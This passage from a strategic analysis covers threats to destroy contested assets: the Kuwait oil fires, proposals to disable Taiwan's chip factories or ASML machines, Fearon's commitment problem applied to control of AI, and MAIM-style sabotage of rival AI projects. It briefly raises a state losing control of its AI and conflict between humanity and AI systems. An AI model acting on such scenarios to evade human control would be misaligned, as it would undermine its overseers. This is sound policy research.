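Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 after accusing it of pumping too much oil and drilling into a field that Iraq claimed. In September the Iraqi government threatened to destroy the region's oilfields if sanctions strangled Iraq, and its troops fixed explosives to Kuwaiti wells. The American-led coalition therefore had months of warning, but the threat did not stop it. The coalition was fighting to reverse the conquest and protect Saudi Arabia, and it could win without Kuwaiti oil, so the value of G was high.

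President George H. W. Bush tried to deter Iraq in turn. In a letter dated 5 January 1991, he warned Saddam Hussein that he and his country would pay "a terrible price" if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons, supported terrorism or destroyed Kuwait's oilfields. The Iraqi foreign minister read the letter in Geneva and refused to take it with him. On 15 January, Bush signed a directive that made replacing Iraq's leaders an explicit war aim if Iraq did any of these things. The directive was secret, so the Iraqis knew only the letter's vaguer threat.

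In a last offer on 22 February, the United States said the coalition would not attack retreating Iraqi forces if they began to leave Kuwait the next day and met other conditions, including removing the explosives from the oil installations. Iraq let the deadline pass. Its troops had started some fires in January, and they started most of the others as they retreated in February. Estimates of the number of burning wells range from 605 to 732. By one estimate, the fires consumed more than four million barrels of oil a day at their peak. Firefighters capped the last well on 6 November, much sooner than many experts had feared.

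Denying oil to the coalition was a minor motive at most, because the coalition did not need it to win. The fires had some military use, since smoke could hide Iraqi troops from aircraft, but revenge on Kuwait and the wish to cripple a competitor were probably stronger motives. Saddam also gave up little by destroying the wells, because he was losing them anyway and Kuwaitis rather than Iraqis would have to live without the income.

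Bush's threat could have worked only by making Saddam expect to be worse off if he destroyed the wells, and it did this badly. It was vague, and Saddam may have expected the coalition to try to overthrow him whatever he did to the wells, in which case restraint would have gained him nothing. In fact, Bush stopped the ground war after 100 hours and left him in power. Bush's letter made the same threat over chemical weapons, and Iraq did not use them. Saddam may have expected much harsher retaliation for a chemical attack, perhaps with nuclear weapons.

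A United Nations commission later awarded Kuwait's state oil company $14.7 billion for the damage to the oilfields, and Iraq finished paying war compensation in 2022. Nobody had announced that price in advance, so it could hardly have influenced Iraq's decision to damage the oilfields.

### Motive, credibility and delegation

| | Toulon, 1942 | Germany, 1945 | Kuwait, 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely motive | Principle: no foreign power should have the ships | Denial, perhaps with contempt for a beaten people | Mostly revenge, with some military use for the smoke |
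| Credibility beforehand | Britain had doubted the promise; Germany hoped to strike too fast | Hitler gave an order and made no threat to the Allies | The coalition saw the explosives and took the threat seriously |
| Who had to act | Crews with standing orders | Germans who would have to live in the ruins | Soldiers who were about to leave |

The threat to burn Kuwait's wells was the most visible of the three, and it failed as a deterrent because the other side was not fighting to own the wells. Similarly, a state's threat to wreck its own leading AI system might deter a rival who hoped to seize the system, but not one who only wanted to stop anyone else from having it and might be glad to see it destroyed. Britain was such a rival in 1940, when one of the options it gave Gensoul was to scuttle his ships.

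Delegation had opposite effects in Germany and Kuwait. German officials resisted because they would suffer the damage themselves, while the Iraqi soldiers were wrecking another country's livelihood. But people may carry out an order even when they object to it. Varley describes how British admirals objected to attacking the French on practical and moral grounds, and Somerville cabled his objections to London two days before he opened fire. He obeyed because his government was firmly in charge and he expected to go on serving it, whereas many of the Germans who disobeyed in 1945 could see that theirs would be gone within weeks. Subordinates are therefore more likely to carry out a ruinous order early in a contest than at the very end, when a leader has the most reason to give it.

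### What the law of war forbids

The law treats an army on foreign soil more strictly than a state defending its own. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid destroying enemy property unless the necessities of war imperatively demand it. Under the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949, an occupying power may destroy property only where military operations make it absolutely necessary. Both rules applied to Iraq in Kuwait, and it is hard to see what necessity could justify burning hundreds of oil wells as its army retreated.

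Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, goes further. Article 54 prohibits destroying things that civilians need to survive, such as crops, livestock and drinking-water works, in order to deny them to the population or the enemy. A state defending its national territory against invasion may still destroy such things on the part of that territory it controls, if imperative military necessity requires it. This exception does not apply to an invader or occupier. Articles 35 and 55 separately prohibit warfare that is meant or likely to cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment, with no exception for a state's own territory. Iraq had not joined the protocol by 1991.

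The 1976 ENMOD convention bans hostile use of techniques that change the environment by deliberately manipulating natural processes, if the effects on another member state are widespread, long-lasting or severe. Any one of these is enough, whereas Additional Protocol I requires all three. The convention deals with using nature as a weapon, for example by causing an earthquake or changing the weather. Most lawyers think it does not cover setting fire to oil wells, which damages the environment without manipulating a natural process in that sense. Iraq had signed the convention but not ratified it.

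The defense of military necessity can cover honest mistakes. In 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic devastated the Norwegian region of Finnmark as he retreated, expecting Soviet troops to pursue him, but they did not follow in strength. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg convicted him of other crimes but acquitted him on the Finnmark charge, finding that he could reasonably have believed the destruction necessary given the information he had.

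These rules generally do not prevent a government from wrecking its own factories or data centres to keep them from an invader, as long as it does not destroy what civilians need to survive or cause environmental damage on the prohibited scale. A government that planned to disable its chip factories would therefore face few obstacles in the law of war, and its own engineers' refusal would be a greater risk to the plan.

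## Taiwan's chip factories and the threat to disable them

In 2021 two American scholars proposed that Taiwan threaten to wreck its own chip factories if China invaded. They were writing about chips in general, but the same factories now make most of the chips that run advanced AI, so the threat also affects who will control AI.

### Why AI depends on Taiwan

Nvidia and other companies design AI chips, but Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of them. TSMC makes more than 90% of the world's advanced chips and more than half of all chips, according to *Why chips have become the world's most contested resource* (Kumar, 2026). The industry analyst Handel Jones estimates that TSMC's Arizona factories provide 10% to 12% of the company's supply, according to SETN's *紐時：輝達、蘋果仍仰賴台製晶片 台積電亞利桑那廠難改變現況* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of a New York Times report. If both figures count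 the same kinds of chip, about 80% of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan.

Chips from Arizona also have to go back to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins several chips into one unit. TSMC does almost all of the world's advanced packaging, according to CNA's *紐時：美國依賴台積電更甚以往 先進封裝成AI競爭關鍵* (2026), which relays another New York Times report.

TSMC in turn depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Each one is about the size of a city bus and costs more than €200 million. Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026), in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*, write that there is no alternative for chips of the five-nanometre generation and later, which include the most advanced AI chips. (Smaller numbers mean newer generations.)

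### The broken-nest argument

*Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021) proposes making China's leaders expect that conquering Taiwan would ruin much of what they hoped to gain. The title comes from a Chinese proverb that no egg stays whole beneath a broken nest.

They begin by arguing that the American threat to fight for Taiwan is losing credibility. They think China could probably conquer the island even if the United States intervened. A Chinese analyst with navy connections told them that China's military aimed to succeed within 14 hours and expected the United States and Japan to need 24 hours to respond. China also has reason to doubt that the United States would fight at all, because a war might turn nuclear.

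They also argue that China needs the factories. In 2020, it made only 6% of the chips it used, and TSMC was its most important supplier. Losing those chips would cripple China's high-tech industries during a war and hurt its economy for years afterwards. The Communist Party's legitimacy rests partly on economic growth.

For the threat to work, China must be sure that the factories would not survive an invasion. McKinney and Harris suggest an automatic mechanism that would destroy them once an invasion was confirmed. Taiwan's leaders would announce in advance that they would never let an enemy have the industry, and the United States would plan to evacuate the industry's engineers. Sweden made a similar threat about its iron mines in the Second World War. In *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, McKinney (2024) writes that the idea also came from a Chinese science fiction series.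 In the series, Earth can deter alien invaders by threatening to reveal the location of both worlds to hostile civilisations that would destroy them.

The last part of the plan is to make peace more tolerable for Beijing. McKinney and Harris use the term "costs of restraint" for what China loses by not invading, and they think these costs are rising as people in Taiwan identify less with the mainland. They want the United States to say clearly that it does not plan to support Taiwanese independence, while still opposing any use of force.

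In the common model, destroying the factories reduces the value of winning. Suppose that China's leaders value conquering Taiwan with its factories intact at 1, holding back at 0 and war with the United States at −4. They invade if they think the chance of war is below 20%, which is their critical risk. If the factories make up 0.4 of the prize and China is certain to lose them, winning is worth 0.6 and the critical risk falls to 0.6 / (0.6 + 4), or 13%. If reassurance also raises the value of holding back to 0.2, the critical risk falls to (0.6 − 0.2) / (0.6 + 4), or 9%.

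| China's critical risk | Holding back is worth 0 | Holding back is worth 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Factories survive | 20% | 16% |
| Factories lost, worth 0.05 | 19% | 15% |
| Factories lost, worth 0.4 | 13% | 9% |

Suppose China's leaders used to see a 25% chance of war with the United States and now see a 14% chance. They would no longer hold back if the factories would survive, or if the factories were worth only 0.05 to them. They would still hold back if they stood to lose factories worth 0.4. The threat to the factories can therefore make up for a weaker threat of war, but only if China values the factories highly.

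McKinney and Harris hope to go further and make Taiwan "positively costly to maintain". China would then lose more than it gained by winning, so it would do better to hold back even if it ran no risk of a wider war. They admit that no single punishment would achieve this, so they add sanctions, guerrilla resistance and perhaps American approval for Japan, South Korea and Australia to build nuclear weapons.

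### How much China values the factories

In *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive*, David Sacks of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that China wanted Taiwan before semiconductors existed and would want it just as much if the island were a poor farming society. He adds that if China's leaders do invade, they will already have accepted the economic costs.

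Eric Chan of the US Air Force makes a related objection, that losing the chip industry would add little to the damage any war over Taiwan would do to China's economy. Cliff (2022) agrees in *Broken Nest*, a US Army War College podcast about the article. China's exports to the United States and Japan alone were worth more than $600 billion a year, nearly 5% of its economy, and would probably stop if China fought those countries.

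McKinney replies that wanting Taiwan is not enough to make China invade. China has wanted it for 75 years and held back because it stood to lose more than it would gain, and the chip industry is now part of that calculation. In 2022 the economist Chen Wenling, a former research director at China's State Council, called for seizing TSMC to protect China's industrial security. McKinney concedes that such statements aren't conclusive and that the threat to disable the factories strengthens deterrence only marginally.

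Sacks and Chan are probably right that the factories are a small part of what China's leaders want from Taiwan. If so, reassurance lowers the critical risk in the table from 20% to 16%, while demolishing factories worth 0.05 lowers it only to 19%. But Chan and Cliff point out that the reassurances McKinney and Harris recommend are already American policy.

Cliff adds that unification would be almost entirely symbolic for Beijing, because China already trades with Taiwan almost without restriction. He thinks China's leaders would accept almost any harm to prevent Taiwan's permanent loss, because they could fall from power if it happened. If they faced that loss, they might have a positive d, and making victory less valuable would not deter them as long as they still preferred victory to a wider war. To be deterred, they would need to believe that they were not losing Taiwan permanently.

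### Who would destroy them

Michèle Flournoy, a former US under secretary of defense, rejected the plan in 2023, saying that destroying TSMC would cost the world economy $2 trillion in the first year and halt manufacturing worldwide. McKinney answers that an invasion would itself do enormous damage, and that sparing the factories would make sense only if the United States meant to buy chips from an occupied Taiwan. Other critics say that demolition would make the worst outcome permanent. McKinney replies that the destruction should be permanent, because China must have no hope of ever using the factories.

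This explains why Taiwan might want to make the threat, but not why anyone would carry it out after it had failed to prevent an invasion. By then the invasion would have done its damage, and wrecking the factories would only add to it. The United States might still wreck them to keep advanced chips from China's military, so the threat may be partly a warning in Schelling's sense. But a government that would rather buy chips from China than have none might hesitate, and Flournoy's reaction suggests that some American officials would.

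The people of Taiwan would have even more reason to hesitate. McKinney and Harris argue that demolition would hurt them far less than a great-power war. But engineers ordered to wreck their own plant would be choosing between a working factory and a ruined one, in a country where they had to go on living. German managers received similar orders in 1945, and many disobeyed.

Taiwan's leaders have also rejected the idea in public. In a 2022 report cited by McKinney, the island's security chief said there was no need to blow up TSMC. In a 2023 report he also cites, the defence minister said Taiwan would not let the United States do so. McKinney argues that they were denouncing an American plot that didn't exist, because he and Harris had left the decision to Taiwan. He blames a Chinese disinformation campaign, which usually left out that the demolition would happen only after an invasion.

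Sacks thinks that even discussing the plan helps this propaganda. In 2023 China's foreign minister asked why the United States was secretly preparing a "plan for the destruction of Taiwan". If people in Taiwan believe that their ally sees them as expendable, they may be less willing to fight. McKinney's defence doesn't solve the credibility problem either, because his original plan required Taiwan's leaders to commit publicly and they did the opposite.

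### Would the machines stop anyway?

Sacks mainly argues that nobody needs to blow up the factories, because they can't run without American and allied equipment. Three American companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, make tools that chipmakers cannot replace, and the United States could forbid the companies to supply an occupied Taiwan. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) likewise attributes deterrence to the whole supply network, which includes Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals and American software. It argues that TSMC's factories would be a reason to invade if the company could make advanced chips from Taiwanese inputs alone.

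McKinney says this reassurance is almost an invitation to take TSMC. He expects Chinese engineers, given time, to find a good enough way to run the factories. They have already used older machines to make more advanced chips than many outsiders thought possible.

Gilli and colleagues give some reasons to doubt that capturing the machines would be enough. Taking a machine apart can show how its components work, but it doesn't provide the experience of making them work together, or the supplier relationships and maintenance skills that keep the machine running. However, they are discussing a machine that reaches China without the factory around it. An army that captured TSMC would also have working production lines and perhaps many of the engineers who run them, which is why evacuating engineers matters to McKinney and Harris's plan.

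A supply cutoff would therefore probably shut down the most advanced production lines quickly, but it might not keep them shut for decades. A shorter shutdown may not deter leaders who value Taiwan for what it would bring them over the next century.

### A switch in the Netherlands

Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML and TSMC had ways to disable EUV machines if China invaded Taiwan. The machines need regular servicing and updates, and anonymous sources said that ASML could use this access to shut them down remotely. After American officials raised concerns, ASML assured Dutch officials that it could do this. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. McKinney writes that the Dutch government had practised using the switch, but Bloomberg reported only that the government had run simulations of an invasion.

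TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, had already told CNN that an invasion would leave the company's factories "non-operable". According to McKinney, Taiwan's technology minister implied just after the Bloomberg report that someone could send the shutdown command over the internet. McKinney saw these statements as a modified version of his own proposal.

A remote switch would remove some of the obstacles to carrying out the threat. Taiwanese engineers would not have to destroy their own workplace, and China could not stop the shutdown just by seizing the factory. McKinney thinks that involving ASML and the Dutch government makes the threat more credible, but it could also raise doubts, because the Dutch would have to risk Chinese retaliation and a world chip shortage to carry out a threat that had already failed. ASML also sells older machines to China and could lose that business.

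Disabling the machines might also be less permanent than demolition. If ASML can turn a machine back on, a false alarm would do much less harm, and the Dutch could offer to restart the machines as part of a peace settlement. But China might then invade in the hope of bargaining to have them restarted. A reversible shutdown is a weaker deterrent under McKinney's argument about making the loss permanent.

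The shutdown command also has to reach the machines. Fifteen fibre-optic cables connect Taiwan to the internet, McKinney notes, and Chinese vessels have already cut the two that serve the outlying island of Matsu, supposedly by accident. China could cut the rest and jam communications before it attacked. McKinney recommends a satellite network such as Starlink, whose satellites can pass signals to one another, and considers the OneWeb service that Taiwan was acquiring too easy to jam. Alternatively, the machines could be designed to stop unless they keep receiving a signal. Cutting the cables would then trigger the shutdown, but an earthquake that broke them could also halt much of the world's chip production.

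Suppose there is a 90% chance that the Dutch give the order, a 70% chance that it arrives and an 80% chance that Chinese engineers can't undo the shutdown. The switch then has only about a 50% chance of denying China the machines. In the example in the section on wartime demolition, the attacker held back only if that chance was above 60%. If a lack of spare parts independently has a 50% chance of stopping the machines, the overall chance of denying them to China rises to 75%. Foreign suppliers and a remote switch are therefore more convincing together than either is alone.

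### Export controls and China's own chips

American export controls restrict China's access to advanced chips and the equipment that makes them. McKinney argues that these controls weaken the threat to disable Taiwan's factories. The fewer chips China can get in peacetime, the less it would lose in a war. The controls also push China to find substitutes.

This argument is convincing for the chips China buys now, but an invader might also hope to gain chips it has never been able to buy. McKinney warns that if China's own efforts fail, taking TSMC may look like the only way to catch up. Export controls thus reduce what China would lose if the factories were destroyed, but they can increase what it hopes to gain by capturing them. A believable threat to disable the factories removes that hope, and McKinney concludes that the controls make such a threat more necessary.

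The controls could also give China a reason to want the factories gone. Suppose losing them would do 1 unit of harm to China and 3 to the United States. If China gave harming the United States more than a third as much weight as avoiding harm to itself, it would prefer to lose them. Threatening to disable the factories would then not deter China, which might even threaten to bomb them itself.

By late 2026, China had reduced its dependence but not ended it. Its leading chipmaker, SMIC, has made seven-nanometre chips by printing patterns repeatedly with older ASML machines, but Gilli and colleagues describe the method as expensive, prone to defects and less competitive with each new generation of chips. In December 2025, Reuters reported that former ASML engineers had helped a Chinese laboratory build a prototype EUV machine. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told ASML that it suspected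 one of the company's EUV machines had reached China. ASML denied this, and nobody has published evidence that one did. A prototype is far from reliable mass production, so capturing Taiwan's factories would still offer China a large technical advance if they kept working.

### What the Arizona factories change

TSMC is also building more factories in the United States. At a groundbreaking ceremony in Arizona on 4 December 2026, President Trump said the company's investment there had reached $365 billion. TSMC corrected the figure to $265 billion, according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026).

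These factories have not yet replaced much of Taiwan's production. Jones estimates that Arizona can make about 30,000 four-nanometre wafers (the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips) a month. Taiwan makes 250,000 to 300,000 advanced wafers a month and is about two generations ahead. Chen (2026) reported in July, in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, that TSMC planned to start installing equipment in its second Arizona factory in late 2026 and in its third in September 2027. The second should open by the third quarter of 2027, but by then TSMC expects to be making a still newer generation in Taiwan.

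The gap is partly deliberate, because Taiwanese rules require overseas factories to stay at least one generation behind those on the island, SETN reports. In July, Trump predicted that the United States would reach a 50% share of chip production. Taiwan's economy minister replied that the United States could never match the 16 plants, including packaging plants, that TSMC was building or planning in Taiwan, according to TechNews' *經長：台積電在台灣將建 16 座廠，美國怎麼蓋都達不到* (2026).

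As American chip production grows, disabling Taiwan's factories will hurt the United States less, so China should find it easier to believe that Washington would support it. But the United States will also have less reason to fight for the island. Supporters of the older "silicon shield" idea expected the Americans to defend Taiwan for its chips, much as they had defended Kuwait for its oil.

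## Why a settlement over AI may not last

An agreement over AI may not last because AI could change the balance of power so quickly that terms which suit both sides this year no longer suit one of them next year. Fearon calls this a commitment problem, because a party cannot bind itself to keep a deal once its power has grown. American promises to defend Taiwan face a similar difficulty, since they may not outlast American dependence on Taiwanese chips.

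A party with a commitment problem would gain by binding itself to a promise but has no way to do so. This differs from Schelling's account of commitment as a bargaining tactic, in which a party binds itself to a threat in order to win more.

Fearon's main example is Russia before the First World War. German leaders feared that Russia's growing army would let it pursue a more aggressive policy in the Balkans, which could break up Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint to avoid an attack, but nobody could have held it to that promise once it was stronger. This problem could arise even if neither side misjudged the other's motives. In Fearon's account, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will later have to accept, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked. He doubts that this fear caused the war by itself, but thinks it made Germany more willing to risk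 one.

### A worked example

Suppose control over AI is worth 1 this year and a total of 9 in all later years, and that A is pulling ahead of B. Either can start a war, which destroys a fifth of the remaining value and leaves the rest to the winner. B would win with probability 0.5 now, but only 0.1 next year.

Fighting now is worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 4 to B, while fighting next year would be worth 0.1 × 0.8 × 9 = 0.72. In Fearon's model the rising side makes all the demands, so next year A will leave B just 0.72. Even if A gives B full control this year, peace is worth at most 1.72 to B, which is less than the value of fighting now.

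| B's options | This year | Afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight now | – | – | 4 |
| Peace on the best terms A will keep | 1 | 0.72 | 1.72 |
| An even split that A could be held to | 0.5 | 4.5 | 5 |

A and B would both prefer a guaranteed even split to fighting now, which is worth only 4 to each. But B fights because it knows that next year A could give it 0.72 instead of 4.5.

B would fight now even if it could make the demands next year. By then A could get 0.9 × 0.8 × 9 = 6.48 from a war, so it would concede at most 2.52. Even with all of this year's control, B would get only 3.52, less than the 4 it could get by fighting now. Powell gives the general rule that bargaining breaks down when one side's power grows by more than fighting would destroy. Here A's value from fighting rises by 2.48, from 4 to 6.48, while a war now would destroy only 2. Powell finds the same mechanism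 in models of coups and long civil wars.

A slower shift in power would preserve peace. If B's chance of winning fell only to 42% next year, A could offer B slightly more than 4 in total and keep almost 6. A would therefore gain by giving away some of its new strength. By an old custom of European diplomacy, states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make compensating gains. Fearon interprets this custom as a way to reduce the rivals' reason to attack. For conflict between humanity and AI systems, Goldstein proposes capping improvements in the systems' capabilities. He expects sudden jumps in ability, perhaps from self-improvement, to make any earlier bargain hard to trust.

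### When the loser can still destroy

In the example above, B fights because it might win. Suppose instead that B cannot win but can destroy the prize, and that its d is 0.3. Destroying everything now is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3 to B.

If B can still destroy the prize next year, A will have to leave B at least 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 at that point, so it is in A's interest to keep a deal that gives B a steady 30% share. But A's lead may soon allow it to protect its data centres and disarm B. In that case B can expect at most 1 from peace, because A will leave it nothing after this year, so B does better by destroying the prize while it can. Any actor with a d above 0.1 would do the same, whereas an ordinary actor with no hope of winning would give in.

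The declining side can sometimes make up for this by committing itself in advance. Fearon points out that it would not need to fight a preventive war if it could bind itself to fight later rather than accept worse terms. In the worked example, a commitment to fight would not be enough, because A would rather fight a war it had a 90% chance of winning than concede more than 2.52. B would have to bind itself to something worse for A, such as wrecking the prize, and stay able to do it.

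A settlement between actors who prefer destruction to losing will therefore last only if it leaves each of them at least its minimum acceptable share at every later date, or first removes its power to destroy. (If a party could also win a war, the settlement has to match what it expects from fighting.)

Removing B's power to destroy raises the same problem. B will not give it up for a promise that A can break the next day, and A can hand over only 1 this year, while B wants at least 3. If A tries to take that power by force, B has a reason to use it first. These problems are the argument for staged handovers, in which each side gives up a little at a time.

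### Lotteries and taking turns

If the two sides cannot divide control, they can still draw lots for it, but a loser who prefers destruction to losing control has no reason to honour the result, and no court can make a state do so. Powell compares such a draw to binding arbitration, which saves both parties the cost of a trial but is of little use if the loser can go to court anyway.

A war partly enforces its own outcome, because the loser has usually lost the means to keep fighting. If the sides settle by lottery instead, the loser still has all its weapons, so even one that doesn't prefer mutual destruction might fight for control over AI if it had a reasonable chance of winning.

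A and B could solve this by both giving up the power to fight and to destroy before the draw, so that the loser could do nothing about the result. Both might agree, since each would prefer a roughly even draw to destruction (d is 0.3 for A and 0.2 for B). But they would have to disarm at the same time, and each would need to be sure that the other had disarmed completely.

Fearon mentions that Mafia bosses have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. A family that loses one contract can hope to win the next, so it has a reason to respect the draw. The loser of a single draw for permanent control over AI would lack that reason, because there would be no later draw to win.

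Taking turns controlling AI might fail for a different reason, because whoever went first might use its turn to become too strong for anyone to make it hand over control. Fearon imagines a similar arrangement for the Spanish throne in 1870, with the rival candidates alternating as king, but it would have broken too many conventions to work.

### Sharing control in practice

Actors can share control over AI, but some ways of sharing it would last longer than others as power shifted.

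The simplest settlement would be for A to run the leading systems and give B a share of the output. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay that applies Fearon's theory to AI, argues that rivals would find a share of the resulting wealth very attractive compared with risking nuclear war, if the leader could guarantee it. But B would receive its share only as long as A kept sending it. A veto would protect B much better if it rested on something physical, such as a key the system can't run without, than if it rested on a seat on a board in A's capital.

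A joint project could prevent the shift in power altogether. *Towards mutually assured cooperation* calls for a shared AI programme under verifiable multilateral oversight. If both sides' engineers built the systems and each side held a copy, B would be in nearly the same position next year as it is now. The danger would then be that one side might run a separate project in secret. Alternatively, the two sides could agree not to build such powerful systems. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that this could work because each state would prefer mutual restraint to a race and would race only if it expected the other to.

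Some concessions make the commitment problem worse because they strengthen the recipient in later bargaining. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded a few tiny islands from Finland, apparently to help defend Leningrad. Finland refused, partly because it expected Stalin to use the islands to press for more, and a war followed that both sides would have preferred to avoid. Advanced chips would also strengthen whoever receives them. Fearon finds that such concessions cause war only if the smallest possible transfer changes the balance of power abruptly. Governments can hand over chips in small batches and watch the effect, but they can't easily hand over a finished model gradually.

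### Could a lead in AI become permanent?

The worked example assumes that B's position collapses within a year and never recovers. Many people who want the United States to race to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at almost everything, assume something similar. Katzke and Futerman argue that this assumption makes racing dangerous, because if the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, its rivals should see the project as a threat to their survival and consider attacking before it is finished. They might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons and hope the conflict stays limited, since neither side would want a nuclear war. In Katzke and Futerman's view, a state can race without a serious risk of war only if its rivals don't understand what is at stake, don't know about the project, or believe they can win the race themselves.

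Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) would make this reaction a policy, with states sabotaging any rival that bids for dominance. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* is more pessimistic about deterrence. It argues that in a winner-takes-all contest, states will race despite a high risk of catastrophe because they consider certain defeat worse. Racing despite such a risk doesn't require a positive d. To accept an 80% risk of catastrophe for otherwise certain victory, a state would need a d of at least −0.25.

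Katzke and Futerman do not claim that the lead would be decisive. They write that it would be only if military power jumped so fast that rivals couldn't keep up and AI undermined nuclear deterrence. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* is more definite, giving a country that built superintelligence alone a more than 50% chance of gaining a decisive advantage. Other countries could then no longer punish it for breaking earlier agreements.

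In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND, Fearon himself argues that AI is unlikely to free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. To disarm a nuclear rival, an attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads all at once. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and move its weapons at random. Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't be enough, because the defender could smuggle bombs into the attacker's country.

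Economic growth would not solve the leader's problem. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with that of the United States, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Turning inventions into factories, weapons and trained units also takes time, which gives rivals a chance to respond.

Fearon makes a strong case that AI would not make conquest easy, though he concedes that his argument would fail if AI could control the minds of leaders or whole populations. But he mainly considers whether one state could invade or coerce another. A country could keep its territory and government and still lose all say over the leading AI systems. To deter that, it would have to threaten nuclear war over what happens in a rival's data centres, and an ordinary actor would struggle to make that threat credible. Nuclear weapons therefore give a trailing state less to fear from losing the race,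 which makes it less tempted to attack, but they don't make a promise to share control much more reliable.

The state leading in AI may be the one that attacks. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, think preventive war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on human-level AI than to prevent one. This fits the theory, because a leader that expects others to catch up is the side whose power is about to decline. A trailing state may not mind being second. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that China might let American companies develop the technology first, then copy their work and expect to put it to better use.

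### Would a trailing state see the shift in time?

A state that doesn't notice its decline has no reason to start a preventive war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that many leaders will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and argues that it is hard to imagine either the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless.

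The evidence that might change their minds is incomplete. Satellites can reveal the size of a data centre, as *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* points out, but they can't show which algorithms are running there, and companies may keep their best models to themselves. Spies could find out some of this. *Towards mutually assured cooperation* raises the concern that rivals will act early because they can't tell when the decisive moment has come.

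In the worked example, B could have a reason to attack even if it thought its chance of winning would probably not fall. Suppose B thinks this chance may fall to 0.1 next year or stay at 0.5 for good. If it stays at 0.5, B can force 3.6 next year instead of 0.72. Even if B gets all of this year's control, peace is worth more to it than fighting only if it puts the probability of the fall below about 21%. A government could therefore be fairly confident that warnings about superintelligence were exaggerated and still have a reason to attack.

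An ordinary B that noticed too late would accept 0.72 and regret not acting sooner. If B also noticed too late but had a d of 0.3 and could still wreck the prize, destruction would be worth 2.7 to it, so it would reject an overconfident A's offer of 0.72 and destroy the prize.

It is unclear whether more information about rivals' progress would help. Sarah Kreps argues in the RAND collection that the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows how far the others have got, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage replies in effect that speed itself is the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety and security. Openness could calm a state that had overestimated its rival's lead but alarm one that had been complacent.

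Mueller emphasises what leaders believe, because a government that wrongly expects a rival to gain a permanent advantage may attack as readily as one that is right. In RAND exercises described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants who thought the first state to build human-level AI would gain an advantage favoured a more aggressive response. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also blame the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting lead for much of the danger, and want states to become more resilient so that coming second looks less disastrous.

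The leader can also try to change what its rivals expect. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could show that it would not trample other countries even if its AI systems allowed it to. Its rivals would only need to be confident enough of this to prefer peace to war. In the worked example, suppose A gives B all of this year's control and promises it half of everything afterwards. B will choose peace if it thinks there is at least a 60% chance that A will keep that promise.

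## Threats to sabotage a rival's AI project

A trailing state that doesn't trust the leader's promises can damage the leader's AI project to keep the race open, a step short of war. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predicted in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states would do this to any rival that tried to dominate the others through AI. They called the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

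### What MAIM proposes

The prediction, like the arguments about preventive war, assumes that rivals would see one state's sole possession of superintelligence as a threat to their survival. The leading state might also lose control of its own system, which would endanger everyone, including its allies. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that powerful states therefore have a strong motive to interfere and, for now, the means to do so. The most advanced AI needs huge data centres that are hard to hide or put underground, and most laboratories have lax security.

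Sabotage could range from covert interference with a model's training, through open cyberattacks, to military strikes on data centres. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* also includes strikes on the energy supply. The most severe attacks would hit assets unrelated to AI. A state would normally start with the least severe actions, which gives the leader in the AI race a chance to back down.

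The main trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own and each generation builds the next. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to discuss in advance which projects would provoke them and how their responses would escalate. They also want inspections, and they want states not to fortify data centres in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. They hope states will panic less if each can see the other's projects and is able to sabotage them. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to lead eventually to formal agreements, because a wary rival would not accept a halt that it had no way to enforce.

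The idea of bombing data centres is older than MAIM. In 2023 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for an international moratorium on the most advanced AI, enforced by member states willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. Under MAIM, by contrast, states make the threat before any agreement exists.

### How sabotage could become mutual destruction

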